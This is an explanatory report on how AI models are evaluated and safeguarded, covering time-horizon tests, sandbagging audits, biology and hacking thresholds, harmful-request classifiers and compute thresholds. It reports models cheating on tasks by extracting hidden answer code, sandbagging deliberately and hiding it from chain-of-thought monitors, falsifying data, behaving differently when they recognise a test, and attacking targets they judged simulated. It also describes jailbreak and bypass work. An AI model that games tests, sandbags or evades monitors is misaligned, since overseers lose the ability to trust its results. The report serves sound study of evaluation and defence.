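The non-profit METR (2026) had a problem with cheating when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

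| How METR scored the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally scores cheating as failure. This assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may just have taken an easier route. Scoring cheating as success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

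METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to readings from a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. By the lowest figure, Sol is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but the testers would still have to choose a scoring rule. The choice depends partly on what they want to know. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. For someone worried about hacking, the ability to find and exploit a fault is a warning, although METR did not design these tasks to measure it. Repairing the faults and running the tasks again would help more than collecting more of the same data. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models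 cheat.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The judgment may well be right, but METR did not base it on the time horizon it had set out to measure.

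OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating somewhat reassured METR, because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests the company would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

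### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two of them imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers, and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes.

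The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy, although it was sandbagging on most of its tests. One of the honest models was small, but the first team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that was underperforming for its size.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. After they trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a test, its scores rose sharply, and they raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. They still classified only two models in five correctly, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing at random.

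A later analysis showed that training on one correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know the most the model can do, but does not need to know why it did worse before.

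The remedy may work less well on a model that fails for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be unusually easy to restore. They had one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so they could not estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and Sol to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, and Sol's also fell. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their chains of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly.

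### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, mainly by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7 percent of samples at the high setting. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, the figures were 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol. The simulation continued real tasks, while Apollo built scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving, which probably explains why Astra recognised Apollo's tests more often.

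In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that it is well behaved, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness from its results by leaving out every coding task where either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This result would be more convincing if Astra wrote down as much of its reasoning as Sol does, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

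Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether the setting was simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that it was, the test would be weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

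### Measuring help to a novice

A test of the model alone does not show how much it would help someone who wants to do harm. This matters particularly in biology, where a person also needs manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured such help directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

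The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but even that difference could be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

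The estimate is imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the completion rates they saw. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

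Such a trial would also be too slow to use in deciding whether to stop a model that is already running. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, who published their results six months after it ended.

A trial can still show how informative a quicker test is. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. They warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since more skilled users or newer models might do better. But they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

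### How OpenAI sets its thresholds in biology

Because laboratory trials take so long, OpenAI relies mainly on written tests to decide what safeguards a model needs in biology. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. To judge this, OpenAI uses four tests and compares each score with an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' performance.

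| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third row depends entirely on how OpenAI treats refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have scored about 86 percent if it had answered those 16 questions as accurately as the other 44, and 70 percent if it had guessed among the four choices on each. OpenAI deliberately uses the higher figure as an upper limit. It could instead measure Astra's accuracy on those questions by testing a version trained to answer everything, as it does for some of its tests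 at the Critical level.

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. The company says that two of those three tests may now be too easy to be informative, and that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

The Critical level in biology concerns helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has less basis for its thresholds here. It set preliminary ones for three of the four current tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that this was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, against a threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three tests. The gap is fairly wide, but a different panel of experts might have led to a different threshold.

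Flaws in such tests can also raise scores. In one test that OpenAI is now retiring, models were meant to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without knowing how many there were, but some early versions of a model worked out from a variable's name that there was only one.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened"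 system must be.

Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI restricted Astra's network access, strengthened the protection of the model's files and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. The company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

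On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. As with AISI's simulated network, the experts could see that the attacks worked.

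Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. The Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to allow release. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers. A fuse can only cut the current, whereas OpenAI still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough after a model crosses the threshold.

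In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

### Caution or judgement

One can write "cannot rule out" as a rule. An ordinary threshold acts when a measured score x reaches a limit T. The cautious version acts when

x + u ≥ T

where u is how far the model's real capability might exceed its score. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or different tools might bring out more, so it makes sense to add something for what they missed. Engineers do much the same when they choose a fuse that opens well before the cable is in danger.

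Under this rule, developers cannot use a poor test as an excuse for inaction, because the less they know about a model, the larger u becomes and the sooner they have to act. This causes more false trips, but a false trip means some unnecessary security and a delay, which is usually much less harmful than a miss. OpenAI acted early with Astra, for example, putting the extra controls in place more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating.

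Nobody has a method for measuring u. METR's middle reading for Sol had an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Taken literally, that reading could not rule out any plausible threshold in hours. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was below the Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI concluded from its tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in Astra. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but in each case people had to decide how much doubt was too much. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to sell.

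In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a decision to deploy a leading AI model is well justified only if the people making it understand the model well enough. They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening the link between a polished safety report and what the people who approve it understand.

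Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should explain the case for safety, respond to challenges and predict how the system will behave. The decision-maker should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, a fictional robot maker and a well-known argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They have not yet tested whether their questions can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a system from one who doesn't.

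For now, "cannot rule out" is a judgement that defaults to caution, and it works only if the people making it are willing to admit doubt. It would be closer to a threshold if developers announced before testing which results would rule out a danger, and let someone outside the company check the results. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for biology are a partial step because they give a number, but its published definition of Critical for hacking doesn't include one.

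## Filters in use against harmful requests

When a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, it usually adds a filter. This is a classifier, often a smaller AI model, that reads each exchange between a user and the main model and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange stops without waiting for human review. These filters are the closest thing to a circuit breaker among the safeguards on publicly available models.

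### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic trains its filters using a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what a user may and may not get from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but restrict help with purifying dangerous chemicals or making them in bulk. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions.

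A language model with no training in refusal then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases them and adds known types of attack. The classifier learns from the results. Each example gets its label from the rule it illustrates, whereas researchers who study deception have few examples whose labels they can be sure of.

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to screen requests to the model and another to screen its answers. After each token the model writes, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Any text written before then still gets through, just as a fuse lets some current through while it melts. In one trial, an installation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the estimate had passed the threshold.

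The developer set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within a fixed limit on wrong refusals. On one collection of everyday conversations, for instance, the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate. The thresholds therefore depend on how many wrong refusals the developer will accept.

### From the first version to the second

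Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found one that worked on their prototype filter. About 183 people made serious attempts, for more than 3,000 hours in total, and none got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical.

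A second version had a longer list of permitted subjects and ran on a smaller model. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It required 23.7 percent more computation and, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The version that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was the first one, which refused too many requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

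Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A linear probe, of the same general kind as the probes for deception, reads the activations of the main model during every exchange. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed them. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

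z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computing time, so the probe can be much more sensitive than a filter that refuses requests outright.

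The comparison covered four designs. A serious bypass here means an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the normal detail.

| Design | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
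| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. In the table, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The two designs in between have lower refusal rates than the final one. The final design's clearest gain is in cost.

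The evidence on bypasses is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious bypass of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have expected 3.7 bypasses, but would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though with considerable effort.

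Google has worked on a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, which passes a request to a classifier that needs more compute only when the score falls between them. Its developers tuned it to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

### The method called "circuit breakers"

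An older method works quite differently. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) changed the model itself so that it could not finish a harmful answer. They called this circuit-breaking, after the electrical device, because it interrupts the process that produces the answer, whatever request started it.

They began with two collections of text. One contained harmful answers, and the other contained ordinary conversations and proper refusals. They then trained a copy of the model while comparing its activations with the original's. If r stands for the original's activations on a piece of text and r′ for the copy's, the cosine similarity

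cos θ = (r · r′) / (|r| |r′|)

is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushed this value down to 0 on the harmful answers, and kept r′ as close as possible to r on everything else. When the altered model starts on a harmful answer, its activations turn away from the direction that would have let it continue, and the answer tends to become incoherent.

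On a small Llama 3 model, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten kinds of test, nine of them attacks, from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with hardly any loss of ability. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that stronger attacks defeated the method and that its claimed robustness might be overestimated.

The "circuit breaker" method builds its effect into the model during training. Unlike a household breaker, it measures nothing while the model is in use and has no threshold for an operator to adjust. Zou and colleagues also call it "short-circuiting", although in wiring a short circuit is a fault that a breaker protects against. The name "circuit breaker" fits constitutional classifiers better, because they have a score, a set threshold and a cut-off.

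### Many false alarms for each real one

If harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's alarms are false, as with the probes for deception. Take an illustrative case with invented figures. A model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and trips on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That gives

true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

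false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. Catching every harmful request would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only one harmless request in about 105,000. Dangerous overcurrents are rare too, but a fuse seldom melts at its rated current, so a blown fuse usually means something was wrong.

Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are too many depends on what happens after each one. If the filter only refuses the request, one harmless request in a thousand goes unanswered, which most users could tolerate. If a person spent five minutes checking each alarm, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. If each alarm closed an account, thousands of innocent customers would lose their accounts every day.

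Anthropic had an unplanned test of this kind when, for 11 months, it left its biology classifiers out of a system used by contractors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A later scan of the 133 million exchanges flagged 1,197 transcripts, about nine per million, and staff who reviewed them found no clearly concerning misuse. However, the scan may have missed something, and contractors are probably less likely than the general public to seek a weapon.

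The gap lasted so long partly because a model still works without a filter, whereas removing a fuse turns the lights off.

Anthropic also uses a slower check that flags conversations for review but doesn't block them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how Claude, after answering, writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involved harm. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments identified 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false positives. The 78 percent measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. In the illustrative case above, 1 percent would mean 100,000 false alarms a day, so reviewers would need the priority ratings to decide what to read first.

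### Filters set to trip too often

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false trips when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its hacking filters to trip on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collects customers' complaints about refusals of harmless questions and reports that Anthropic expected the filters to trip in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. When a filter trips, the request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes false trips less disruptive, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them.

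Anthropic made its filters stricter after a single report of a bypass. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that the filters should have blocked, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic argues that the work was routine and that weaker models could do it too. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also wrongly flags ordinary programming more often.

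In biology the change went the other way. Fable 5 started with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut handovers to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The company checked that the classifier still generally trips on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for misses. If the classifier catches nearly as much as before, better rules can reduce false trips without causing many more misses, which moving a threshold cannot do. Makers of arc-fault breakers made similar progress when they learned to recognise the steady pattern of a lamp dimmer.

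### Where the content itself is the danger

Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for them. A filter can therefore block them by recognising the content, without working out what the user wants. This is the developers' best argument for filters, and the low refusal rates support it, since a company can block a narrow, well-described subject without disrupting many other conversations.

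Sharma and colleagues add that a filter can be useful even if it leaks. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers at many successive steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. They assume, from the record of their most successful tester, that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

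0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent. They offer their model as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who finds a method that works at one step may well find that it works at the next, which is why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

The argument is weaker for subjects where honest and dishonest people need the same information. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Vaccine makers have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it. A filter can recognise that a request is about venom or a virus, but it cannot detect harmful intent from the wording, as with the question about cleaning products.

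Anthropic ran into this difficulty with five groups of users it described in September 2026. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) recounts one case in which a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and the user was affiliated with a military research institute. The classifier had identified the subject correctly. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers' aims were benign, and that it acted on the context and on signs that they were hiding something. After a filter flagged the activity, people decided to ban some accounts and limit others to older models.

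### GTG-1002

In hacking, even the subject of a single request may look innocent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

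The operators misrepresented their purpose, and the individual tasks "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", so a filter could have scored each task correctly and still let them all through. The sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. Anthropic spent the next ten days determining its extent and banning accounts as it identified them.

Heat can be added up in a measure like I²t because every unit of it does the same thing to the insulation. A filter that tripped at a set total of suspicious activity would treat spies and security testers much the same, since testers also spend days probing networks for weaknesses, with the owner's permission. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out whose networks they are and whether the owner agreed.

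### Checking the user instead

Since the words of a request may not reveal its purpose, some developers check who is asking. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this for computer security. CyberScoop reported in May 2026 that it had launched with three levels of access, from an ordinary model to a more permissive one for authorised attacks on a client's systems. Defenders had reason to want such a programme because many were facing high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

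OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of software attacks. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters and 2.0 percent without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. The filters made little difference on these requests because Sol's training made it refuse nearly all of them.

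To get this access, users have to prove their identity, sign legal statements about what they will do, and accept monitoring and restrictions on use. A company can check most of this against documents before the first request arrives, much as an electrician matches a breaker to a cable before switching on the power. Anthropic has similar arrangements for selected security partners and for life scientists. It also uses identity in a weaker form with the general public, by considering "account trust signals" on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to reduce false trips.

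Vetting should make harmful requests rarer among the people who can use the permissive model, and it gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. It does not show what a person intends. A credential check might have confirmed that the grant applicant worked at a military research institute without establishing what the virus was for. An approved employee may also turn against an employer, or a thief may take over an approved account. The risk of theft is one reason to welcome OpenAI's requirement that individual Daybreak users have hardware security keys from September 2026. Strict vetting also shuts out honest people who lack an employer or the right papers.

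Knowing who a user is does not show how the model will behave. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model pursues something its users did not ask for. It advises Daybreak customers to run these models in environments isolated from sensitive systems and the open internet.

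## Quantities already metered in AI: computation and network traffic

Filters and identity checks help a company guess what a user wants. The company can also directly measure how many calculations its chips performed, how much data left its network, and how much an agent spent. These quantities are as easy to read as the current in a wire, and any of them could trigger a switch. But such a cut-off is useful only if the quantity rises with some danger.

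### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations and about a year for 10²⁶. Real training runs take longer, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

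Developers can also estimate the total before they start. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

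A regulator can know a model's training compute before the model exists, unlike the results of any test of what the model can do. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out the chips can confirm the amount of compute used without seeing the model or its data.

People still disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, 14 percent. Near a threshold, 14 percent could still matter, since it would bring a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations to just over 10²⁶. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has made the main run relatively less important, so leaving out later training now omits more of what makes a model capable.

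### What the laws do with the number

As of 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can try to show that their model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

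In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the figure at 10²⁶. Developers above it had to tell the government about their plans and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used the same figure in SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Anyone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute must publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

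A company that crosses one of these thresholds must run tests and complete paperwork, and people then decide what the results mean. The thresholds themselves don't switch anything off.

Nobody derived the numbers from a known safety limit, either. The AI Act's guidelines also set a lower threshold, above which a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper of early 2025 suggested 10²² operations for this threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* now gives 10²³. Both figures are defensible, but nobody would revise the heat limit of PVC tenfold within months.

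### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency improves g-fold each year. After t years, the same ability takes

10²⁶ / gᵗ

operations. This falls to 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, or after

t = log 10 / log g

years. A law with its threshold at 10²⁶ begins to miss such models as soon as efficiency improves, and one at 10²⁵ begins to miss them after t years.

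The best way to estimate g is to compare models across several years, but benchmarks become too easy too quickly for that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Among models trained by the same method, they expected capability to rise with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

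Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year's better methods therefore do as much as multiplying compute by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family alone gives a rate of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of 3, which is also within the range.

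| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Years until 10²⁵ operations do the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | Never |
| 3-fold | Earlier estimate | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.3 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 0.6 |

Chips also get cheaper, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with a 6-fold annual gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability about 7.8-fold a year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in computing. After two years of such gains, an equally capable model would cost a little over $1 million, which many more organisations could afford.

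The largest developers are also spending more, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators could then have far more models to examine and still miss a dangerous one that took less compute to train.

Heim and Koessler see reasons both for raising the threshold and for lowering it; a higher one would reduce the workload, but a lower one would reduce the misses. The Commission can change the EU figure without a new act of parliament. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to a State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A cable's I²t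 limit does not need yearly revision, because the amount of heat that copper can withstand does not change from year to year.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker opposed these thresholds before most of them took effect. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified the number it chose. She also cites harms that grow with model size well below either threshold, such as models memorising private data.

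Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the approximation above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10²³. Some small models may therefore perform better because they were trained with more compute. Hooker's claim that better data and methods are changing the relationship between compute and performance is stronger, and Ho and colleagues' estimates confirm it.

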